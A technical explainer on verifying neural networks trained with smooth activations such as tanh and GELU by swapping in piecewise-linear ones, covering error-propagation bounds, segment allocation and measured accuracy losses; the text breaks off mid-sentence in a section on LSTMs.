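# Accuracy loss when networks trained with smooth activations are verified as piecewise-linear networks

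## Why networks are trained with smooth functions and verified with straight segments

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training program sets by working through examples. In a feedforward network, values move in one direction through a series of layers, and each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the sum:

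z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

output = f(z)

Training determines the weights and biases, but the designer chooses the activation function f beforehand. An activation function is necessary because without one, any number of stacked layers reduces to a single linear function. The following four choices are common.

| Activation | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 |
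| hard tanh | max(−1, min(1, z)) | flat at −1, then a line of slope 1, then flat at 1 |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | flat at 0, then a line of slope 1 |
| GELU | z · Φ(z), with Φ(z) the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z | a curve that stays close to ReLU away from zero |

Tanh, GELU and the sigmoid are smooth activations, meaning their graphs have no corners. The sigmoid, eᶻ / (eᶻ + 1), is tanh rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Hard tanh and ReLU are piecewise-linear because they consist of straight segments.

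Many networks have smooth activations, but most exact verification software needs piecewise-linear ones. One workaround is to replace tanh with hard tanh in the trained network, keep the weights, and verify the result. This swap produces a different function, which may classify fewer examples correctly. The swap loss is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

### What a verifier decides

Formal verification checks whether a property holds for every input in some region, which usually contains infinitely many, whereas testing runs the network on only a finite number. The standard example is robustness, which means that an image the network classifies correctly keeps the same classification as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount.

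Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, tested whether slight changes to an image of a 3 could make a small handwritten-digit network classify it as a 4. Each pixel's intensity could change by at most 8%, and pixels near the border could not change. Ehlers's verifier, Planet, showed in under two minutes that no such image exists. With the limit raised to 12%, it had found no answer after four hours.

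Verifiers generally search for a counterexample. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines a verification query as a network N and a condition P. The task is to decide whether any input x and output y satisfy both y = N(x) and P(x, y). To check robustness in a region, one lets P stand for "x lies in the region and y is the wrong answer". Any solution then gives an input on which the network fails, and if there is no solution, the network is robust throughout the region.

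A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. A verifier that is both sound and complete can still be slow, as the four-hour run shows. One that is sound but not complete sometimes stops with "unknown".

### Why straight segments suit exact tools

A ReLU neuron has two cases, which Ehlers calls phases. Either z is at most 0 and the output is 0, or z is at least 0 and the output is z. Hard tanh has three:

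- z ≤ −1, and the output is −1
- −1 ≤ z ≤ 1, and the output is z
- z ≥ 1, and the output is 1

Within each case, both the condition and the output are linear. So once a solver has fixed a case for every neuron, the whole network becomes a list of linear equations and inequalities. If the property is linear too, finding a counterexample becomes a linear program, which fast, mature algorithms can solve. The solver must still search the combinations of cases. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for linear arithmetic, while mixed-integer solvers encode each choice in integer variables.

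A toy network with one input and two hidden neurons shows the procedure. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let

y = f(2x) + f(x − 1)

with f the hard tanh. Two neurons with three cases each give nine combinations. The first neuron receives values between 0 and 2, which rules out its lowest case. The second receives values between −1 and 0, so the middle case covers it entirely. Two combinations are left. For x up to ½, y equals 2x + (x − 1) = 3x − 1, which is at most ½. For x from ½ upwards, y equals 1 + (x − 1) = x, which is at most 1. Two small linear problems have proved that y never exceeds 1 anywhere in the region.

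Verification is difficult because the number of possible combinations of segments grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations, and one with n hard tanh neurons has up to 3ⁿ. For ten neurons, the maximums are 1,024 and 59,049, and for a hundred they are about 10³⁰ and 5 × 10⁴⁷. Isac and colleagues note that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

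Solvers rule out most combinations without checking each one, much as the toy example ruled out seven of its nine. Planet first computes lower and upper bounds on every neuron's value and drops the cases that those bounds exclude. It then encloses each undecided ReLU in a triangle of linear constraints and fixes phases one at a time. If the linear program has no solution after, say, five phases are fixed, Planet discards every combination containing those five at once. It also looks for the smallest group of phases that causes the failure, since a smaller group rules out more combinations.

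The bounding step mattered more than the choice of solver. On 500 queries about a vehicle-collision network with 21 ReLU neurons and some max-pooling nodes, Ehlers found the SMT solver Yices and the commercial optimiser Gurobi too slow to be practical. But with Planet's linear constraints added to its input, Gurobi outperformed Planet in most cases.

### Why tanh is harder

No finite list of linear cases describes tanh. One can cut its input range as finely as one likes, and each piece is still curved, so fixing a case for every neuron never produces a linear program. Writing the neuron down exactly takes an equation such as

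y · (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) = eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ

which multiplies unknowns together and puts one of them in an exponent. The first attempts did not get far. Ehlers recalls a method by Pulina and Tacchella from 2010, tried on networks of 6 nodes, and a 2015 study by Scheibler and others in which 26 nodes were already a challenge. Those figures are history now. Later verifiers enclose the curve between two straight lines, a technique called linear relaxation, and handle far larger smooth networks. What they give up is completeness: when the enclosure is too loose, the verifier may be unable to settle the question. In 2023 Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer on every network with smooth activations.

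A class of questions is decidable if one algorithm answers every question in the class correctly after finitely many steps. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that statements about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and order are decidable. These include every question of whether a piecewise-linear network with rational weights satisfies a linear property. Tarski then asked whether such statements remain decidable when the exponential function is added, and the question has been open since the 1950s.

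Isac and colleagues tied network verification to Tarski's question with a proof in two directions. The first is short. Every tanh or sigmoid neuron can be rewritten as an equation in exponentials, like the one above, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify these networks. The second direction is the surprising one, since it turns arbitrary statements about exponentials into verification queries. It needs a further activation, NLReLU, defined as ln(max(0, z) + 1). For x between 0 and 1, the inverses of the sigmoid and tanh combine with NLReLU to give

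σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x

because the terms in ln(1 − x) and ln(1 + x) cancel. With a logarithm in hand, multiplication follows from ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, and a restricted form of the exponential follows from that. An earlier result by Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie carries the argument from the restricted exponential to the full one.

The equivalence therefore holds for networks that may use sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU together. NLReLU is rare in practice, and without it only the first direction is established. Verification of an ordinary tanh network would be decidable if Tarski's question had a positive answer, but a negative answer would not settle whether it is decidable. The theorem does not cover GELU.

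Tarski's problem was still open in the second half of 2026. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026), dated 24 June, gives a new proof that the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. That conjecture, which is unproved, concerns how much algebraic independence there must be among numbers and their exponentials. In September the physics text *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still listed decidability as a conjecture. No solution appears to have come out since.

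Some papers on verification nonetheless describe the problem for tanh or sigmoid networks as undecidable. That is a much stronger claim than the theorem supports, and the conditional results point the other way. If the real form of Schanuel's conjecture is true, Tarski's theory is decidable, and so is the verification of tanh networks. Anyone who holds that tanh verification is undecidable is committed to that conjecture being false. (A related theory, which adds the sine function and the constants π and log 2 to the exponential, is known to be undecidable, but tanh networks do not need the sine.)

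Isac and colleagues also cite two earlier results that make the open problem less important in practice than it may seem. Verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, and computing a network's largest and smallest outputs to within a chosen error tolerance is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. A user who can accept a small error therefore faces the same broad class of difficulty with either activation. Straight segments have their clearest advantage when a user wants an exact answer from existing solvers.

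### Why anyone trains with smooth activations

Piecewise-linear networks are easier to verify, and many people train with ReLU. But neurons with piecewise-linear activations can stop learning, which is one reason to train with smooth activations instead. Training adjusts each weight using the gradient, which measures how much the error would change with a small change in that weight. To compute the gradient for a weight in an early layer, the training program multiplies the slopes of the activations between that weight and the output. Hard tanh has slope zero wherever its input lies outside −1 to 1. If a neuron's input is outside that range for every training example, the product is zero and the neuron's weights stop changing. A ReLU neuron can get stuck in the same way if its input is always negative.

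The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), which is positive everywhere, so some gradient always passes through. But at z = 3 the slope is only about 0.01, and multiplying a few such factors leaves almost nothing, which is one reason ReLU displaced tanh in many deep networks. Usable gradients are therefore a real but not decisive benefit of smooth activations. GELU is partly a compromise because it behaves like ReLU for large inputs and still has a slope for moderately negative ones. Language models such as BERT and GPT-2 were built with GELU, and anyone verifying such a network has to take the activation as given.

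Control engineering supplies a stricter reason. To show that a controller brings a machine safely to rest, an engineer may look for a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy V that is positive away from the resting point and falls along every path the machine can take. If the machine's state x changes at the rate g(x), the condition is

∇V(x) · g(x) < 0

at every state except the resting point. When a neural network represents V, this condition refers to the network's gradient, and a ReLU or hard tanh network has no gradient at its corners. There are ways to patch the definition there, but a smooth network avoids the issue. A swap is also more drastic in this setting, because it disturbs the slopes as well as the values. At z = 1 tanh has a slope of 0.42, while the slope of hard tanh jumps from 1 to 0. Networks trained to satisfy differential equations have a similar need, and sometimes for second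 derivatives, which for a piecewise-linear network are zero wherever they exist.

### The trained, the verified and the deployed network

"The network" may refer to three different functions: the one training produced, the one the verifier analysed, and the one that runs in the product. A proof about the function the verifier analysed applies to another only if the two are the same, or if someone has bounded the difference between them and allowed for it in the proof.

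In the toy network, a verifier can correctly prove a property of the hard tanh version that is false for the tanh version. For x between 0 and 0.05, the hard tanh version outputs y = 3x − 1, which is at most −0.85, so a sound and complete verifier will prove that y stays below −0.8. With tanh, y is tanh(0) + tanh(−1), or about −0.76, at x = 0 and rises from there, so the property is false at every input in the range. A verifier can also report a failure that the smooth network does not have. At x = 1, the hard tanh version outputs 1 and the tanh version outputs 0.96, so a verifier checking whether y stays below 0.98 would report such a failure.

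Someone who swaps activations therefore has to choose which network to ship. The proof covers only the piecewise-linear network, so shipping the smooth one to avoid the swap loss means shipping a network that hasn't been verified. A third option, which Ehlers suggested in 2017, is to train an initial model with exponential linear units, which are curved for negative inputs, then approximate them with ReLU nodes and fine-tune the result. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the accuracy has to be measured again.

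Even without a swap, the three functions rarely match to the last digit. Developers often remove the softmax, a final step that turns scores into probabilities, before deployment. This doesn't change the classification, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. Rounding is harder to dismiss. Planet computes in double precision with a fixed safety margin of 0.0001, while the completeness theorems assume exact real numbers. A deployed network may run on a chip that stores weights as small integers and reads tanh from a table, and a proof about the ideal tanh network does not automatically cover that chip either.

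## How the error of one activation grows into an error of the whole network

A proof about a piecewise-linear network applies to the smooth one only when combined with a bound on the difference between their outputs. That difference starts in individual neurons, where a few lines of algebra are enough to find it, and the weights of later layers can then enlarge it.

### One neuron

Hard tanh and tanh agree at zero. For z between 0 and 1 they differ by z − tanh(z), which grows with z. Beyond 1 the difference is 1 − tanh(z), which shrinks. The worst point is therefore the corner, where the difference is

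1 − tanh(1) ≈ 0.238

The same holds at z = −1 by symmetry. This is the approximation error of the swap, and it is 12% of the range from −1 to 1.

ReLU exceeds GELU by |x| · (1 − Φ(|x|)), which peaks at about 0.170 near |x| = 0.75 and is zero only at x = 0. Replacing GELU with ReLU therefore raises the output of every neuron with a nonzero input, whereas replacing tanh with hard tanh raises positive outputs and lowers negative ones.

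A finer approximation has more segments. The usual construction picks points on the curve, called knots, and joins neighbouring knots with straight lines. On a segment from a to a + h, the curve and the line differ by

½ · |f″(ξ)| · (z − a) · (a + h − z)

where f″ is the second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends, and ξ is some point in the segment. The product of the two distances is greatest halfway along, where it equals h²/4. Hence

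approximation error ≤ (h²/8) · max |f″|

For tanh, |f″| is largest at z ≈ ±0.66, where it is about 0.770, so knots 0.5 apart give an error of at most 0.024, a tenth of the error of hard tanh. For GELU, |f″| is largest at zero, where it is 0.798, so the same spacing gives an error of at most 0.025.

The knots only need to cover a limited range of inputs. Timmons and Rice (2020), in *Approximating Activation Functions*, fitted their replacements for tanh between −5.5 and 5.5, because tanh is very close to −1 or 1 outside that range. If an error of 0.024 is acceptable, the range can be much smaller. Tanh reaches 0.987 at z = 2.5, so ten segments between −2.5 and 2.5 and a flat one at each end are enough. That makes twelve pieces, compared with three for hard tanh.

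Halving the spacing doubles the number of segments and quarters the error. The error falls more slowly for look-up tables, which return one stored value for a whole stretch of inputs. Where tanh has slope 1, a single entry stays within 0.024 of the curve only over a stretch 0.048 wide, so a table would need about a hundred evenly spaced entries to match the twelve straight pieces. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) gives a rule for choosing the number of entries from a target accuracy before the solver runs.

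### From layer to layer

Let Eₖ be the largest difference between the two networks at any neuron of layer k. A neuron in the smooth network computes f(z), and its counterpart computes g(ẑ). The functions differ, and so do the inputs, because ẑ comes from outputs that are already slightly off. Adding and subtracting f(ẑ) separates the two causes:

|f(z) − g(ẑ)| ≤ |f(z) − f(ẑ)| + |f(ẑ) − g(ẑ)|

The last term is at most the approximation error, ε. The other term is at most L · |z − ẑ|, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. For tanh, L is 1, the slope at zero.

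The biases cancel in z − ẑ, which leaves a weighted sum of the previous layer's errors. That sum cannot exceed Eₖ₋₁ times the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. Writing M for the largest such sum in the layer, its weight norm, gives the recursion

Eₖ ≤ ε + L · M · Eₖ₋₁

Take three tanh layers with weight norm 2 and exact inputs, so that E₀ = 0:

- E₁ ≤ ε
- E₂ ≤ ε + 2ε = 3ε
- E₃ ≤ ε + 2 · 3ε = 7ε

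With knots 0.5 apart, the bound is 0.024 × 7, or about 0.17. With hard tanh it is about 1.67. The table below also covers two finer spacings and a ten-layer network, whose multiplier is 1,023 instead of 7.

| Replacement for tanh | Pieces | Approximation error | Bound, 3 layers | Bound, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard tanh | 3 | 0.238 | 1.67 | 244 |
| knots 0.5 apart | 12 | 0.024 | 0.17 | 25 |
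| knots 0.25 apart | 26 | 0.0060 | 0.042 | 6.2 |
| knots 0.1 apart | 80 | 0.00096 | 0.0067 | 0.98 |

Two tanh outputs can differ by at most 2, so a bound of 1.67 is nearly useless and a bound of 25 gives no information. For a swap from GELU to ReLU, adding and subtracting g(z) instead of f(ẑ) means that the recursion uses the slope of ReLU, which is at most 1, instead of the slope of GELU, which reaches 1.13. The bound for three layers is then 7 × 0.170, or 1.19. How much an error of that size matters depends on the network, since GELU outputs have no upper limit.

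How the total error grows with depth depends on whether L · M is above or below 1. At 0.9, the total error never exceeds 10ε, however deep the network, but L · M is seldom that small in trained networks. A neuron with a hundred inputs and weights of typical size 0.1 has a weight sum of 10. In *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025), the weight norms of an 18-layer image network and a ten-layer ReLU network often rose well above 1 during training on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The product of such norms grows exponentially with depth.

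Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, prove a finer version of the recursion, which keeps a separate slope and a separate error for every neuron. Unrolled from the first layer to the last, it bounds the difference in an output y by a weighted sum:

|y − ŷ| ≤ Σ Sᵢⱼ · eᵢⱼ

Here eᵢⱼ is the approximation error at neuron j of layer i, and Sᵢⱼ is a constant that bounds how strongly an error there can affect the output. In the three-layer example, with one neuron per layer, the constants are 4, 2 and 1. The first layer has the largest constant because two more layers can amplify its error.

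### Why the bound is usually pessimistic

A chain of three neurons shows how far the bound can be from the truth. Let

y = f(2 · f(2 · f(2x)))

Every weight is 2, so the bound for hard tanh is again 1.67. The hard tanh chain reduces to a single hard tanh of 8x. It differs most from the tanh chain at x = 1/8, where it outputs 1 and the tanh chain outputs 0.72. This difference of 0.28 is about a sixth of the bound.

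The bound is loose because a neuron with a large error tends to feed into one that shrinks it. At x = ½, the first neuron has the maximum error of 0.238, since it outputs 0.76 with tanh and 1 with the piecewise-linear version. The second neuron receives 1.52 and 2, where tanh is almost flat. Its outputs are 0.91 and 1, so the error shrinks to 0.09, while the recursion gives a bound of 0.715.

Schwartz and colleagues attribute most of the slack in their bound to this effect, because they use each neuron's steepest slope over its entire input range rather than its slope at the inputs that actually occur. They say the bound is also loose because it ignores cancellation between errors. If two neurons both err by +0.1 and feed the next one with weights 1 and −1, the errors cancel, but the recursion adds their absolute values and gives 0.2.

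The later layers amplify a first-layer error by at most the product of their norms, which robustness researchers know as the simplest limit on how sharply a network can react to its input. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this bound as often too conservative. It holds for any activation with slopes between −1 and 1, so it doesn't use the fact that the slopes of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are never negative. A tighter bound needs extra information of this kind because, according to *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, no substantially better bound holds for every network with the same norms.

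Training can make the product informative, though. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers with a limit on this product. With an activation built from sines and cosines, they reached a lower training loss than several more elaborate methods for most of the limits they tried. They did not swap activations, but the result suggests that much of the product's looseness comes from training networks without regard to it.

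Another response is to estimate the typical error and give up the guarantee. In *Measuring Model Complexity of Neural Networks with Curve Activation Functions*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2020) replaced the tanh and sigmoid activations of trained networks with short tangent lines and kept the weights, as a swap does. Their recursion has the same form as the one above but uses average errors and slopes over the training data instead of the worst ones. It treats a layer's input as independent of the error it carries, which is rarely exactly true, and assumes errors are small enough to drop a remainder term. The resulting estimate cannot support a proof, but it is closer than the worst-case bound to the error a test set would show. In their networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons, errors in the earlier layers again had the larger amplification factors. They were measuring network complexity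 and did not run a verifier.

### When an output error changes a classification

A classifier chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose replacing the smooth activations with piecewise-linear ones changes every score by at most δ. The leading score can fall by δ while the runner-up rises by δ, so the gap can shrink by at most 2δ. If the gap in the smooth network is larger than 2δ, the piecewise-linear network chooses the same class. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this as a lemma about any two sets of scores.

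Only examples with a gap of 2δ or less can change class, so the swap loss is at most the share of test examples that the smooth network classifies correctly with a gap that small. If 3% of the test set falls into this group, the loss is at most 3 percentage points. It may well be lower, because many of those examples will keep their class and some that the smooth network misclassified may become correct. For the same δ, the loss can range from zero when the classes are well separated to substantial when they are close together.

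In the three-layer network, with the tanh outputs as scores, knots 0.5 apart guarantee that the swap won't change the prediction for any example with a gap above 0.34. Hard tanh would need a gap above 3.3, but no gap can exceed 2. The bound therefore does not limit the swap loss for hard tanh, and the loss has to be measured.

The bound can be tighter than 2δ when the scores are plain weighted sums of the last hidden layer, with no activation after them. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) bounds the difference between two scores directly, using the difference between their rows of weights. If one class has the weights (1.2, 0.8) and its rival has (1.0, −1.0), the gap between their scores is a weighted sum with weights (0.2, 1.8). When each hidden neuron is off by at most E, the gap therefore changes by at most 2E. Bounding the scores separately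 gives 2E for each, and so 4E for the gap. The direct bound is smaller because both classes weight the first neuron almost equally, so an error in that neuron hardly affects the gap.

For a linear classifier, *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* (2016) bounds the probability that rounding flips a decision. The paper studies low-precision hardware and doesn't involve a verifier. Its bound grows with the square of the rounding step and with the average of 1/score², where a score of zero marks the boundary between the classes. Inputs close to the boundary dominate that average. The formula doesn't transfer directly to replacing a smooth activation with a piecewise-linear one, because the errors are then systematic, but the dependence on inputs close to the boundary does.

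The worst-case method works well when the initial error is tiny. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same recursion for rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic, where each operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. One of its networks reads Roman numerals from 1 to 3,999, and the network's outputs cleared the decision threshold by 57 times the accumulated error bound. The initial error for hard tanh is millions of times larger, so similar amplification leaves no margin.

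### More segments, more cases

Smaller errors need more linear pieces, and an exact solver that works by splitting cases has to deal with each piece. For a hundred neurons, replacing hard tanh, which has three pieces, with a twelve-piece approximation raises the maximum number of combinations of pieces from 5 × 10⁴⁷ to about 10¹⁰⁸. Each further doubling of the pieces per neuron cuts the approximation error to a quarter and multiplies the maximum by 2¹⁰⁰.

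Verification actually takes less computation when the region under study is small. A neuron whose input varies by only 0.3 touches at most two segments of length 0.5, and Li and colleagues, like Ehlers, drop the other segments before solving. This helps less in deeper layers, where the computed input ranges widen, and for properties that must hold over the whole input space.

In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022) wanted to prove that a network is fair, in the sense that any two similar people receive similar outputs. They enclosed each activation between two piecewise-linear curves that converge on it as the number of grid points M grows. Each neuron adds 2M variables to a mixed-integer program, and the worst-case solving time is exponential in the number of variables. When M was small, grid points placed according to the sigmoid's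 height gave better bounds than evenly spaced ones, because they cluster where the curve is steep and cover the flat ends with a few long segments.

Li and colleagues measured the trade-off between tighter bounds and more binary variables on a sigmoid network for handwritten digits, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Their method encloses each activation between flat steps above and below. They designed it for Ising machines, special-purpose optimisation hardware on which binary variables are scarce. On 100 test images, increasing the steps per neuron from 2 to 64 raised the share of verification questions with a definite answer towards 100% at every perturbation size they tried, but it also raised the number of binary variables from 96 to 3,072.

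Encoding the steps in binary cut the count at 64 steps to 288. But the solver must still distinguish 64 alternatives per neuron, and the encoding needs 826 constraints instead of 250.

Flat steps are also inefficient, because the error shrinks only in proportion to their width. Li and colleagues prove that their method always reaches an answer once the steps are narrower than |m|/(2C), where m is the smallest gap between the correct class and a given rival anywhere in the region, and C grows through the layers like the recursion above. For the three-layer tanh network C is 14, so at a gap of 0.5 the guarantee requires steps narrower than 0.018. Straight segments pass the 2δ test at the same gap with knots 0.6 apart.

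The number of pieces also depends on the network's weights. Hu and colleagues trained small tanh networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then built piecewise-linear copies, aiming for an average output error of 0.1. The copy of an ordinarily trained network had 45,772 linear regions. Penalising large weights during training reduced this to 545 with one common penalty and 382 with another. Smaller weights keep the inputs of tanh near zero, where the curve is almost straight, and amplify errors less.

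Many verifiers for smooth networks avoid the trade-off by using a linear relaxation. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) calls an older tool, NeVer, unscalable because of its piecewise-linear constraints.

### Dividing a fixed number of segments

If a solver can handle only a limited number of pieces, it makes sense to put them where they reduce the output error most. Hu and colleagues allocate pieces greedily, starting with one tangent line per neuron and repeatedly adding segments to the neurons whose own average error would fall most. This treats all neurons as equally important. Schwartz and colleagues instead weight each neuron by its effect on the output and choose the whole allocation at once.

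Their method first finds the best segments for each activation separately, using an algorithm that Richard Bellman published in the 1960s. The algorithm lays a fine grid over the neuron's input range and, for each pair of grid points, computes the largest gap between the curve and the line joining them. The best approximation with q pieces consists of a first piece up to some grid point and the best approximation with q − 1 pieces from there on, so the algorithm tries every grid point where the first piece could end and keeps the one that gives the smallest maximum error. A single run gives the lowest error for each number of pieces.

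The second step picks one row from every neuron's table so that the weighted sum Σ Sᵢⱼ · eᵢⱼ is as small as possible and the total number of pieces stays within the budget. This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a limited space. It is NP-complete in general, but an algorithm can solve it in time proportional to budget × neurons × table length.

Suppose each neuron's error in the three-neuron chain is inversely proportional to the square of its number of pieces, and the budget is 36 pieces. Giving each neuron 12 pieces yields a bound proportional to 4/144 + 2/144 + 1/144, or 0.0486. The best split is 15, 12 and 9, which yields 0.0440, only 9% lower, because extra pieces bring diminishing returns. Larger gains require neurons that differ more, either in their curves or in their effect on the output.

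Schwartz and colleagues tested the method on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), in which every unit learns its own activation curve. They used a mixed-integer solver to compute a guaranteed output range for each network, including each unit's approximation error as an extra bounded variable. The range should therefore contain the original network's outputs as well. The baseline also used Bellman's segments, but gave every unit the same number of segments.

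With an average of five pieces per unit and inputs within 0.01 of zero, the optimised allocation gave a narrower range on 10 of 13 benchmarks, the same range on one and a wider range on two. The counts were the same for inputs within 0.1. For a weather-forecasting network with 22,200 parameters, the width fell from 0.715 to 0.511. On the two benchmarks where the range was wider, the method also did worse than plain interval arithmetic, so the paper's claim of "consistently" smaller widths is too strong. The weights Sᵢⱼ come from the pessimistic bound, and the method relies on their being right relative to one another, as they evidently were on most of these networks.

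The uniform allocation did poorly. On 7 of the 13 benchmarks, its range at 0.01 matched that from interval arithmetic to three decimal places, and on many networks adding pieces did not reliably narrow the range. With the optimised allocation, ranges generally tightened as the budget grew. Computing this allocation took longer than verification on the smallest networks but a negligible share of the time on the three largest. It needs to be done only once per network, however many properties are checked.

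Each experimental result comes from a single run. The theory includes a correction for what the curve does between grid points, but the program omits it because it looked negligible in the cases inspected, so the ranges are not strictly proved. No tanh or GELU networks were tested. In those networks every neuron has the same curve, so the 9% from the toy example may be a better estimate for them than the 29% from the weather network.

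The widths also show how much error remains. One benchmark network was trained to multiply its two inputs. When both inputs are within 0.01 of zero, the true product never exceeds 0.0001 in size, yet the computed output ranges were 0.94 wide with the uniform allocation and 0.96 wide with the optimised one. If the network fits its target at all well, nearly all of that width is approximation error. More pieces would reduce the error, but computations for the largest network in the study, with 53,200 parameters, reached the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem at all but the smallest piece budgets.

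## How much accuracy is lost when the activation is swapped and the weights are left alone

For hard tanh, the worst-case bound is too loose to be useful, so the swap loss has to be measured. Most of the measurements come from hardware designers, who replace tanh or GELU with a table or a few straight segments because exponentials are slow and take up space on a chip. They then check the network's accuracy on test examples. None of the teams in this section ran a verifier, and many of their replacements would not suit one, but their results show how changing the activations affects a trained network.

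### Staircases in image networks

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Design Space Exploration of Neural Network Activation Function Circuits*, built small logic circuits for tanh and for SELU, which is a straight line for positive inputs and levels off for negative ones. Their tanh circuit divides the inputs from 0 to 2 into equal steps and returns one fixed value on each. Beyond 2 it returns 1, and for negative inputs it returns the same values with the sign flipped. This step function approximates tanh less closely than the same number of connected line segments would.

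In a name like tanh_7_4, the first number is how many output bits the circuit has, and the second is how many input bits. Four input bits give 16 steps between 0 and 2, each 0.125 wide. One of the seven output bits is for the whole number and the other six are for the fraction, so the height of each step is a multiple of 1/64. The circuit tanh_5_4 has steps of the same width but rounds their heights to multiples of 1/16, while tanh_7_6 has 64 steps.

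The team trained three networks with the exact activations. They tested LeNet-5, a small network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST; VGG-16, which has 16 layers, on CIFAR-10; and AlexNet, which has eight, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives each network's accuracy with the exact activation and the change in percentage points with each circuit. The ImageNet figures are top-1 accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the right class has the highest score.

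| Activation | LeNet-5, MNIST | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact tanh | 96.15% | 87.17% | 42.39% |
| tanh_5_4 | −0.20 | −5.07 | −8.16 |
| tanh_7_4 | −0.05 | −1.96 | −7.83 |
| tanh_7_6 | +0.04 | −0.29 | −7.23 |
| exact SELU | 97.67% | 86.79% | 39.26% |
| SELU_5_4 | +0.04 | −4.15 | −0.12 |
| SELU_7_4 | +0.01 | −4.47 | 0.00 |
| SELU_8_5 | +0.37 | −0.69 | +0.37 |

According to the paper, the team swapped the activations at the validation stage and did not retrain. This appears to be wrong for ImageNet. According to the team's own code page, *Activation Function Demo*, which has the same figures, the swap alone removed nearly all of AlexNet's accuracy, so the team retrained the network with the staircase in place. For SELU, retraining was not enough, so they also added batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers. The loss of 7.83 points is therefore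 what remained after retraining. The loss from the swap alone was much larger, but neither the paper nor the code page gives a figure for it.

Retraining would also explain why finer approximations helped much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, finer step heights cut the tanh loss from 5.07 points to 1.96, and four times as many steps cut it to 0.29. On ImageNet, the same refinements only cut it from 8.16 to 7.23. Once the weights have adapted to a particular step function, its precision should matter less, and the remaining loss may depend mostly on how well the retraining worked. The SELU results on ImageNet don't show the effect of a swap alone, because the added batch normalisation also changed the network.

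The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures probably come from swapping the activation without retraining. The code page has one set of weights for each of these datasets, but separate "unretrained" and "retrained" sets for ImageNet. However, SELU_8_5 gained 0.37 points on MNIST (37 of the 10,000 test images), which fits this explanation badly because it is the closest of the three circuits to exact SELU and should have changed the fewest predictions.

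Between −2 and 2, the staircase function tanh_7_4 differs from tanh by 0.042 on average. When Yang and colleagues stored a slope with each value, which turns the steps into sloping segments, the average fell to 0.005. For hard tanh, the average over the same range is about 0.087, twice that of the staircase, so hard tanh could lose more than the 1.96 points lost on CIFAR-10. The case that matters most for exact verification is replacing tanh with hard tanh in a trained network and leaving the weights alone, and none of the experiments in this section tested it.

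Yang and colleagues conclude that networks are generally insensitive to the precision of the activation. Their CIFAR-10 results don't support this, since rounding the step heights more coarsely lowered accuracy by three points by itself. *Accurate and Efficient Hyperbolic Tangent Activation Function on FPGA* (2016) contradicts their conclusion even for MNIST, reporting that accuracy depended strongly on how closely the circuit approximated tanh.

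### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its own output back in, so an error in an activation can recur at every step. The most common design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), uses both sigmoid and tanh. In their survey *Deep Neural Network Approximation for Custom Hardware*, Wang, Davis and colleagues (2019) report that piecewise-linear approximation lowered an LSTM's accuracy by 0.63 points on TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded English sentences.

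Guan, Yuan and colleagues ran the experiment in *FPGA-based Accelerator for Long Short-Term Memory Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their accelerator ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, and computed with 32-bit floating-point numbers, so rounding is unlikely to have caused the loss. But Wang and colleagues do not state whether Guan's team retrained the network, and the 0.63-point loss is due to the swap alone only if Guan's team did not.

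The survey lists four other recurrent designs tested on the same data and describes their accuracy losses as negligible, without giving figures. One of them, *C-LSTM* (2018), approximated sigmoid and tanh with 22 segments. These designs also compress or round the network in other ways, but there is no sign of the collapse that Yang's team saw with AlexNet.

The number of segments probably matters a great deal here. An LSTM updates its memory C at each step t by

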